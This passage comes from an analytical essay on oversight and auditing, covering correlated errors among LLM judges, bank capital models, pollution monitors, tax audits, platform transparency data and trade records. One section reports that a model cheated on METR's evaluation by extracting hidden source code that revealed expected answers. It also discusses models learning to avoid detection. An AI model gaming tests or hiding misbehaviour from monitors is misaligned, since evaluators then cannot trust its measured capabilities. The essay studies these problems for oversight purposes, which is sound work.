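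Other 2026 tests also found that models struggled to produce accounts that someone else could check. The agents in *FrontierFinance* (2026) were good at extracting data and at intermediate reasoning but fell short of reliable, auditable work. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) traces many failures to mistakes in extracting, aligning and calculating data, which spread through the later steps. Such a mistake would be hard to find from the final report alone, so a company that automates its accounts needs to keep the intermediate figures, as the factory needs to keep its minute-by-minute readings.

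Models may also skip the monthly closing of the books. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put models in charge of a simulated company's finances for up to 132 months. Gemini 3.1 Pro closed the books in 10% of months, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 26% and GPT-5.4 in less than 1%. Missed closings are probably easier to fix than wrong citations, because a company can schedule the closing and a regulator can easily see that a month is missing.

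### Judging other systems

Under the Mills Review's plan for the FCA, software agents would test the evidence that firms submit. If a firm's software prepared that evidence, one AI system would be judging another's work. Researchers have studied this arrangement mostly on questions with known answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33%. In a second set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even if they came from different companies.

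A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark wrong answers as right. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

To measure how similar two models are, a researcher has to allow for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Suppose that two independent models are each right 90% of the time. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so 82% agreement is what one would expect by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is

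(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5,

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a more detailed version that also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and considers how much probability each model gave to each answer.

In one experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for the accuracy of the models they judged, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

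This suggests that a company could improve its chances of a favourable review by using a model similar to the regulator's, even if it chose the model for other reasons. But Goel and colleagues found only a correlation. Proving that similarity causes favouritism would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. They also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers.

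Tests of newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five fairly small models with two sets of instructions each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. By a standard formula, the panel provided as much independent evidence as

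10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

judges. This doesn't mean that any three or four of the judges would have done as well as all ten, but it does mean that a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks.

Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. A regulator that bought AI judges from three suppliers might therefore get much less protection than it expected.

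Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers. Several accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong reference answer, and the test will count this as a shared mistake. This matters most for the best judges, since they make few other errors.

Adding weaker judges increased the independent evidence but did not always improve the verdict. When five smaller models joined six stronger ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%. In the earlier calculation of shared error, a less accurate technician helped because any one checker could catch a breach. In a majority vote, weak judges can also outvote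 strong ones that are right. A regulator looking for hidden breaches might therefore do better to investigate whenever one independent checker objects, if it can handle the false alarms.

Even a different type of AI may not be independent enough to check another's judgments. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study tested only two decision models and could not determine why the two kinds of judge shared errors. Possible reasons include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters.

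Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and identify mistakes the judges share. The factory's regulator would need examples from hours when an inspector had independently measured the exhaust, rather than quiz questions.

### Measuring a model that cheats

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into a different problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated such attempts:

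| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates robust. The factory's hourly average also depends on whether the flagged minutes count, but an inspector could settle that by finding out whether a technician was there. METR could identify cheating, but it could not tell from this whether the model could have completed the same tasks honestly.

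METR still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put the model below the lower threshold, High. METR may well have been right, but because its own measurement had failed, it had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI, the company it was assessing, had supplied.

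OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and OpenAI had reported it. A future model that cheated less in tests might worry METR more, since training could have taught it to avoid detection, as with the clean reports in Christiano's story. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because an assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

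## Statistical studies of bank models, pollution monitors and tax audits

METR had to assess a model partly from figures that its developer supplied. Banking regulators have been in a similar position since 2007, when the international rules known as Basel II began letting large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Riskier loans require more of it, so a bank saves money if its model makes loans look safe. But borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers with data on enough loans can compare the banks' predictions with what happened.

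### How a bank's estimate becomes a capital requirement

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted banks' assets into a few broad classes and set a fixed requirement for each. This gave banks a reason to pick the riskiest borrowers within a class, who paid more interest but required no extra capital. Basel II kept a version of this system, called the standard approach, and offered an alternative based on banks' own estimates. For a company loan, the alternative works as follows:

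1. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year.
2. A formula turns this probability into a percentage called a risk weight.
3. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight, and must hold capital worth 8% of the result.

The formula in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* also uses the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, the amount owed at that point and, in some cases, the loan's remaining term. The regulator supplies standard values for these in the simpler "foundation" version, while the bank estimates them too in the "advanced" version.

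Saudi Arabia's central bank publishes a table of the resulting weights, SAMA's *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022). It assumes that the bank would lose 40% of the loan in a default and that the loan has two and a half years to run. On a loan of €1 million to a large company, the weights imply these amounts of capital:

| Reported probability of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
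|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61.88% | €49,500 |
| 1% | 82.06% | €65,650 |
| 2% | 102.09% | €81,670 |
| 2.5% | 108.58% | €86,860 |
| 3% | 114.17% | €91,340 |

A bank that reports 1% when the true figure is 2% therefore holds about €16,000 too little capital, or a fifth less than it should. The capital it should hold for a €1 million loan would then support about €1.24 million of loans. The reduction is largest for borrowers who already look safe. Lowering the estimate by half a percentage point reduces the capital by about €16,000 if the estimate was 1%, but by only about €4,500 if it was 3%.

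### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, tested the banks' estimates with loan records from Germany's central bank. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 applied to use their own models, and these made about half of the loans. Supervisors had to approve the models separately for each portfolio, such as loans to small businesses, and the bank first had to show that it had used them internally for at least three years. During the changeover, which could take up to five years, a bank had some loans under the new approach and others under the old one. It reported a default probability for both groups, but only the estimates for the first affected its capital.

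The delay lets researchers compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks, one that has already moved its manufacturing loans to the new approach and one that is waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default within a year. Loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them, so the two estimates should be about the same. Behn and colleagues found that for the same company in the same year, estimates that counted towards capital requirements were 22–29% lower than estimates that did not. Correcting the gap would raise the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5–17.5%.

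The lower estimates were also less accurate. From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated default rate for loans under the new approach was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), an earlier version of the paper, put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Germany had a recession in this period, and estimates based on past data tend to be too low in a recession, but the same banks' estimates for loans still waiting to move to the new approach were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The gap between the two groups also persisted through the recovery.

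Another possible explanation is that banks moved unusual portfolios first. But supervisors generally approved the best models first, and the approved models were somewhat better at predicting which borrowers would default. If anything, this order should have made the estimates for those loans more accurate.

### Did the banks know?

Banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the new approach and 7.9% on other loans. The difference also appeared between loans to the same company in the same year. If the banks had believed their own low estimates, one would expect them to charge less. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the risk but did not report it to the supervisor.

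This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the default rates. The records did not include interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. A bank can also charge more for reasons unrelated to risk. In an early draft of the paper, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) considered whether banks had more market power in the portfolios they moved first.

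The pattern of underestimation points the same way as the interest rates. Estimates fell furthest below actual defaults where a low estimate saved the most capital:

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from reported estimates | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
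| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Part of this pattern would appear even if the banks were honest but imprecise, because the loans with very low estimates would include many whose risk a bank had underestimated by accident. But if the banks were only imprecise, the loans with the highest estimates should have defaulted less often than predicted, and they defaulted more often. Across all four groups, using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

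Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower probabilities than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year. So did banks that depended more on income from lending. Larger banks underreported less, contrary to what one might expect. Behn and colleagues suggest that large banks may have had other ways to reduce their capital requirements, but they had no firm prediction about size beforehand.

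None of this required anyone to falsify a number, unlike Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests. A bank's default estimate for an existing borrower did not change significantly when the portfolio containing the loan moved to the new approach. The problem was in new lending, where estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before it.

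A likely reason is that estimates rest partly on judgement. A loan officer may hear that a company is about to lose its biggest customer, which will not appear in the accounts for months. The estimate was a fair proxy for risk before the reform, when recording such a rumour helped the bank avoid a bad loan. Once capital depended on the estimate, recording the rumour also raised the bank's capital requirement. An officer could leave it out without lying, and the supervisor would see a model that worked exactly as approved.

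The early draft also examined whether supervisors had instead caused the errors by making banks stick to approved models that could not adapt. If so, banks with more discretion should have done better. Yet loans under the advanced approach, where banks estimated more of the inputs themselves, generally had lower risk weights and higher losses than those under the foundation approach.

The reform also led banks that adopted the new approach to increase their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't. Many of these banks used more than a hundred models with thousands of parameters. Only large banks could afford this, so the rule gave them an advantage over small competitors. The loan records show how a regulated firm can weaken a rule in practice without influencing anyone at the regulator. This evidence is not enough to establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the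 records cannot show who persuaded regulators to adopt the rule or why.

### Why yearly checks can miss the problem

Banks had to compare their estimates with actual defaults every year and correct any model that was wrong. For the safest borrowers, this check is unlikely to work at a single bank. In the lowest group in the table, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. If a bank has 100 such loans and they default independently, the chance that none defaults in a given year is 94% at the reported rate and 59% at the actual rate. A supervisor could therefore learn very little from a year without defaults about which rate was right.

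The researchers had nearly 60,000 observations in that group. The reported rate implied about 36 defaults and the actual rate about 315, a difference that chance could hardly explain. A supervisor could make the same comparison by pooling records from many banks. This would show that the banks were too optimistic as a group, but not necessarily which ones were.

Supervisors can also inspect the models. Beyer and Kund's *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models* studies inspections that the European Central Bank and national authorities carried out between 2014 and 2020. Inspectors examine a model at the bank and grade each fault from F1 to F4. If serious faults suggest that the model underestimates risk, the supervisor can order the bank to hold more capital until it fixes them, for example by requiring it to multiply the model's default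 probabilities by a set factor.

In that period, 267 inspections ended in such an order. The extra capital totalled tens of billions of euros, while the ECB's fines up to the end of 2020 came to only €44.3 million. The number of faults in a model made little difference to the extra capital. A few severe faults, mainly in how banks handled their data, accounted for most of it. An inspector who checked only the mathematics would probably have missed many of them, just as an auditor who read only the factory's averaging program would miss the false flags.

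These figures do not show how often models are wrong. Inspections usually happen because a bank wants approval for a new model or a major change, and many end without an order. Some banks add a margin to their estimates to allow for error, and Beyer and Kund cite other supervisory data in which a sizeable share of models did not underestimate risk. The size of each order also reflects the inspectors' judgement of what the estimate should have been, a less independent measure than a count of defaults.

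As of August 2026, the Basel Committee still lets approved banks use their own estimates, within limits. One is a minimum probability of default, which stops a bank from using an estimate at or very near zero. A newer limit, the output floor, stops a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below a set share of what the standard approach would give. If the share is 70% and the standard approach gives €100 billion, a bank whose models give €50 billion has to use €70 billion. But a bank whose models give €85 billion could still save capital by lowering its estimates until the total reaches €70 billion.

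Beyer and Kund advise some scepticism about older studies of bank models, since newer rules have replaced those in force during the periods studied. The German results are therefore better evidence of how banks respond to such a rule than of how accurate their models are today. Behn and colleagues think simpler rules that leave banks less discretion might work better. But fixed weights would bring back the incentive to pick the riskiest borrowers in each class, and if strict rules led every bank to judge risk the same way, all of them could make the same mistake at once.

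### Taking the measurement out of interested hands

A regulator can also stop relying on measurements from those who benefit from them. China did this for air quality by introducing monitors that reported automatically. Previously, local officials controlled the pollution readings they sent to the central government, which judged the officials partly by those readings. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), the economists Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch in different cities and found that it rose once local officials lost control of the readings.

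The main reason to think the earlier figures were too low is that readings rose when cities changed their monitors. Air pollution varies with the weather and factory output, but there is no reason to expect either to make it worse on the day a city switches. Because cities switched on different dates, a single national event could not explain all the increases. The rise does not by itself prove that officials lied, since a new instrument may be more sensitive than the old one or stand in a dirtier place. One way to rule this out would be to run the old and new instruments side by side for a while, with someone independent reading both.

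Gujarat's regulator also got more truthful reports, but it did so by giving human auditors a reason to be accurate. China's automatic monitors replaced the people who recorded pollution readings, but people could still tamper with the air being sampled. A court in Xi'an later convicted environmental officials who had stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors' air intakes. The gauze filtered out pollution before the instruments could measure it, so the software would have correctly transmitted readings that were too low.

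Known cases of tampering with pollution monitors cannot show how common it is, because officials who do it well are not caught. A city might also lower its readings legally by washing the streets around each monitor. The readings would then be accurate at the monitors but understate pollution in the rest of the city. A regulator could look for both problems by moving portable instruments around a city without notice and comparing their readings with those from the fixed monitors.

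### Choosing whom to audit

German banks and Chinese officials controlled measurements that regulators used to judge them. In American tax audits, the agency itself decides what to measure and whom to check, and it can treat people unfairly even without interference from a regulated firm. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), by Elzayn and colleagues, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at higher rates than others, although it does not collect data on race or use race in its selection software.

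The disparity came largely from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. A hypothetical choice between two tax returns shows how a selection rule can have this effect. A low-paid worker's return has an 80% chance of containing a $2,000 mistake, while a business owner's has a 40% chance of containing a $20,000 mistake. If the agency wants to avoid audits that find nothing, it picks the worker. If it wants to recover as much tax as possible, it picks the business owner, since the expected amount is $8,000 instead of $1,600. If Black taxpayers are more common among returns like the worker's, an agency trying to avoid audits that find nothing will audit them more often, even if no one considers race.

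In models by Elzayn and colleagues, audit selection rules designed to find the most unpaid tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but rules designed to avoid fruitless audits or to focus on wrongly claimed credits tended to. The agency could have defended any of these aims as neutral and efficient, so only a comparison of their results could show how they affected different groups.

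Since nobody had recorded taxpayers' race, the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and where they lived. These estimates are often wrong about individuals but can still be informative about averages. Suppose one large group of taxpayers is 10% Black and the IRS audits 0.5% of its members, while another large group is 70% Black and the IRS audits 1.1%. If audit rates differed only by race, the rate would be 1.4% for Black taxpayers and 0.4% for everyone else.

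That condition may not hold. The IRS might audit everyone in the second group more often, whatever their race, because incomes there are lower or more people claim the credit. The simple calculation would then exaggerate the difference between Black taxpayers and their neighbours. It could also understate the difference if the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others within each group. Researchers cannot tell which is happening from names and addresses alone, so the method is better for estimating a plausible range than an exact figure.

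An outsider with only published audit statistics could not have done this research. The researchers needed confidential tax returns and a record of which ones the IRS had audited, and they also used results from audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. As with the FCA's agent, checking only the cases a rule selects reveals nothing about the rest, so a rule that concentrates on one group may appear justified by the mistakes found there. Random audits make it possible to test whether another rule would have done better. Defaults serve the same purpose in the German study, but they happen without any action by the regulator, whereas random audits require the agency to spend money checking people it has no reason to suspect.

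After the study, the IRS acknowledged the disparity and said it would substantially reduce audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and some similar credits. The planned reduction targets the part of the system where the researchers found most of the disparity. To find out what the audit rates are now, someone would have to repeat the analysis on later returns, and the IRS would again have to give them access to the records.

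## What outsiders can reconstruct from regulatory databases and company accounts

Unlike the IRS's audit files, some regulatory records are open to everyone. The European Union requires online platforms to publish a downloadable record of each decision to remove or restrict a user's content. American securities regulators have an even larger database, which covers orders to buy and sell shares, but only regulators can search it. Both resemble the elaborate bookkeeping in Christiano's story, which ensures that someone is liable for whatever a machine does. Company accounts are much older and have a similar purpose. They show investors and regulators what each company owns and owes.

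### The EU's record of moderation decisions

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. It must also send the statement to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which opened in September 2023. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) call this arrangement "automated transparency". In early September 2026 the database listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

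That percentage is a poor guide to social media. According to Maynard, who analysed the database for a personal blog, Google Shopping files the large majority of the statements, and nearly all of them concern product listings that don't belong on the service.

Each statement has 35 fields. One gives the type of violation, which the platform picks from a list of 17, including three catch-all categories. The law requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the law sets no benchmark, so the regulated companies decide how much detail is enough. Most statements cite only a breach of the platform's terms and conditions.

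A statement, like an entry in a register of government algorithms, is the organisation's own description of what it did. But platforms must also publish periodic reports with totals, so an outsider can check whether the statements and totals agree. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) did this for eight large social media platforms, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The table shows how many times each platform said it had enforced its terms on its own initiative, excluding YouTube's advertisements.

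| Platform | Public database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

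Some of the gaps may come from actions filed under the wrong heading. In its statements, Snapchat attributes 1.76 million actions to notices of illegal content from users and others, but in its report it attributes 2,961. Even if Snapchat took all 1.76 million on its own initiative, they would account for less than a tenth of the 19 million actions missing from the database.

The platforms also describe automation inconsistently. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but did not mark a single statement as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had usually acted on the day the content appeared. They think companies interpret the same terms differently and that separate teams may prepare the database entries and the reports. X had the worst database entries of the eight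 platforms and one of the best reports. Outsiders can tell from the mismatches that the figures can't all be right under a common definition, but not which figures are wrong or whether anyone meant to mislead.

Outsiders can sometimes catch a mistake in a company's figures by checking them against data the company doesn't control. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google suggested it might have counted some people more than once because they used several devices, but the figure covered only signed-in users.

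Platforms must also report how well their automated systems perform. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for its system for user content, where recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches. Both figures could be true. Together with the 86% precision that YouTube reported, they would fit a system that examined 100,000 items, about 1,080 of which broke the rules, and caught one or two of those. The system would still be right about nearly 99% of the items because that many were harmless. YouTube may also have calculated the figures differently or made a mistake, since every other platform reported a recall of at least 52%. Outsiders can see that the recall figure needs explaining, but they cannot run the system to find the explanation.

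### Checking a sample

The size of the database is not what prevents an audit. Suppose that a platform wrongly removes about 1% of the posts it acts on, and that an auditor wants to estimate this rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of decisions she must check is

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 38,000.

The required sample size is almost the same whether the platform made ten million decisions or a billion. Reviewing 38,000 decisions at five minutes each would take about 3,200 hours, or less than two years' work for one person. Each platform would need its own sample, because a single sample from the whole database would consist mostly of shopping listings. Reviewing samples from eight social media platforms would take about 25,000 hours, which a regulator could staff.

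However, the statements contain only metadata, and nobody can link them to a particular post or user. The auditor might learn that software removed a video for hate speech on a Tuesday, but she cannot watch the video, even if she has a sample of 38 million statements. Similarly, someone with only the factory's hourly averages cannot see the minute readings.

Some of the posts are illegal or would identify the people who wrote them, so there are good reasons not to publish them. A regulator could instead choose statements at random and require the platform to show the corresponding posts confidentially to an independent auditor. This would require the platform to keep the posts and be able to match them to the statements, and the sample would have to be drawn after the platform had filed the statements. The sample would also leave out harmful posts that the platform never acted on. The DSA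 already gives researchers some rights to platforms' data, but Trujillo and colleagues cite work describing substantial barriers to using those rights.

Users who appeal have often seen the post, and the DSA lets them take disputes to independent bodies outside the courts. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved in one period, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Users are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that platforms get half of all their decisions wrong. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reports that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed for an independent review.

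### The record of American share trading

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. This temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that existing records were not good enough to fully reconstruct the day's orders. The main system collected records from brokers who belonged to what is now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees them. As FINRA (2026) explains in a letter to the SEC, that system did not directly receive orders and trades on the exchanges, and it left out options. Investigators had to combine its data with each exchange's own records, which was slow and prone to error.

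In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They reported that it was complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

The CAT links different firms' reports about the same order. For example, a pension fund might ask its broker to sell 10,000 shares. The broker sends 6,000 to one exchange, where they are sold, and 4,000 to another, then cancels the order for the 4,000. Each firm reports only its own steps and attaches an identifier to each. The CAT uses the identifiers to link the steps and gives the whole order a single number, so an investigator can follow it from the fund's instruction to the sale and the cancellation.

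Cancelled orders matter in spoofing cases. A trader who wants to buy shares cheaply might place large orders to sell, wait for the price to fall, buy, and cancel the sell orders before anyone accepts them. An older system that regulators still use covers only completed trades, so it would show an ordinary purchase, while the CAT would also show the cancelled orders. FINRA uses the CAT to look for spoofing, insider trading and other abuses, and the SEC has cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders.

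Reconstructing the sequence of events also requires accurate clocks. If one exchange's clock is 50 milliseconds fast, a cancellation that happened before a trade may appear to have happened after it. Brokers already have to synchronise their clocks, and a new SEC proposal would extend some of these requirements to the exchanges and FINRA for the first time.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Over 252 trading days, that is about 610 billion a day, roughly ten times the plan's 2016 estimate. The SEC had expected the CAT to cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After several cuts, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

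In March 2026, brokers' records had an error rate of 0.46% for shares and 0.14% for options, according to a newsletter from the CAT NMS Plan (2026), which runs the system. These rates include only the reporting errors that the system detects, so they might not include a false record in the right format.

Over several years, the SEC also removed names, addresses and other personal details from the CAT in response to concerns about privacy and security. Investigators can still follow a customer across brokers and exchanges by a coded number, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This protects millions of people who are not suspected of anything, and is only a modest obstacle for regulators. The public cannot use the CAT, so they cannot check how well regulators use it. They can see more of the EU's database, but a regulator can establish more facts with the CAT.

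### Who controls the trading record

The exchanges that help run the CAT are also subject to the SEC's oversight. In June 2026 the exchanges and FINRA had 28 votes in total, and important decisions needed 19. Four groups of exchanges under common ownership held 21 votes, and by FINRA's account as few as two groups could block a decision. FINRA had one vote, although it oversees off-exchange trading, which makes up more than 40% of share trading. FINRA told the SEC that the arrangement was inefficient and conflicted, and asked the SEC to take over. FINRA has its own interests, since one of its subsidiaries operates the system under contract.

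An exchange that wanted weaker surveillance could use its votes to underfund the system or delay improvements. But the disputes that have become public are mostly about who should pay, and a company may resist a large bill without wanting to hide anything. These disputes fall well short of proving capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 order on funding the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) but left the system intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement, which splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's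 broker and the seller's broker. A trade association challenged that order within days. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all, and in February the court put it on hold until mid-July.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would still report much the same data, but the SEC would drop the set limits on error rates. Firms would instead have to correct their mistakes and keep written procedures for doing so, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

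If the SEC adopts the proposal, the exchanges will lose their votes. Congress could still weaken the system by cutting its budget, but an industry that wanted this would have to lobby legislators instead of outvoting FINRA. A budget vote would at least leave a public record for anyone investigating capture.

### How Enron and Wirecard defeated their auditors

The customer behind a coded number is often a company, and other companies may own it, lend to it or guarantee its debts. An investigator has to read accounts and contracts to find out who controls it and who would bear its losses. Two well-known frauds show how such documents can mislead even an auditor with access to the company's files.

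Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, used special-purpose entities, which are companies set up for a single deal. The accounting rules of the time let Enron leave such an entity's debts off its balance sheet if, among other conditions, an independent investor had put in at least 3% of the money and could lose it. For an entity worth $100 million, $3 million of outside money could keep up to $97 million of debt off Enron's balance sheet. In one entity, Chewco, the supposed outside investors had borrowed much of their stake from a bank, and cash from a partnership that included Enron secured part of the loan. Too little of the outside money was at risk, so Enron should have counted Chewco's debts as its own. An auditor who saw the investment but not the side agreement about the cash would have thought Chewco met the 3% requirement.

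Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, claimed to earn much of its profit through partner companies that processed card payments in places where it had no licence. It said a trustee held the proceeds in bank accounts in Asia. The auditors had documents supporting this, but in June 2020 the two Philippine banks named in the latest documents said those documents were false. Wirecard then admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Germany's financial regulator had treated the group as a technology company and directly supervised only its bank, so it could see little of what the partners abroad were doing.

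Wirecard's books, the partners' figures and the trustee's letters all agreed, but none of them came from someone independent who could see the money. Their agreement gave no more assurance than agreement among three AI auditors that share the same mistakes. A direct answer from the banks was better evidence than all of them combined. Enron's auditors would have needed more than a bank's confirmation of the balance, because Chewco's money was real. They needed to know where it had come from and who stood to lose it.

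### Investment ties in the AI industry

AI companies also have complicated financial relations with one another, though these are largely public and complexity is not evidence of fraud. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, according to an FTC post about the study. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

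In return, the cloud companies received shares in the laboratories or their revenue, along with certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights, according to an FTC press release. Many of the agreements also require the laboratory to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Staff Report Highlights Risks in Partnerships Between Cloud Providers*.

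A cloud company might invest $1 billion in a laboratory that then spends $600 million of it on the investor's computers. The cloud company records a $1 billion investment and $600 million of sales. Both entries are true, and the laboratory gets computing power it needs. But an analyst forecasting the cloud company's sales should probably treat this customer differently from one that raised its money elsewhere, because the sales may shrink if the investment stops. She would need to know how much the laboratory spent with its investor, which may be in a contract she cannot see. She would also have to guess how much it would have spent there without the investment.

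Chip makers have similar ties. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI deployed data centres using Nvidia's systems. A reader could learn the companies' plans from the announcement, but would need later accounts to find out how much Nvidia invested.

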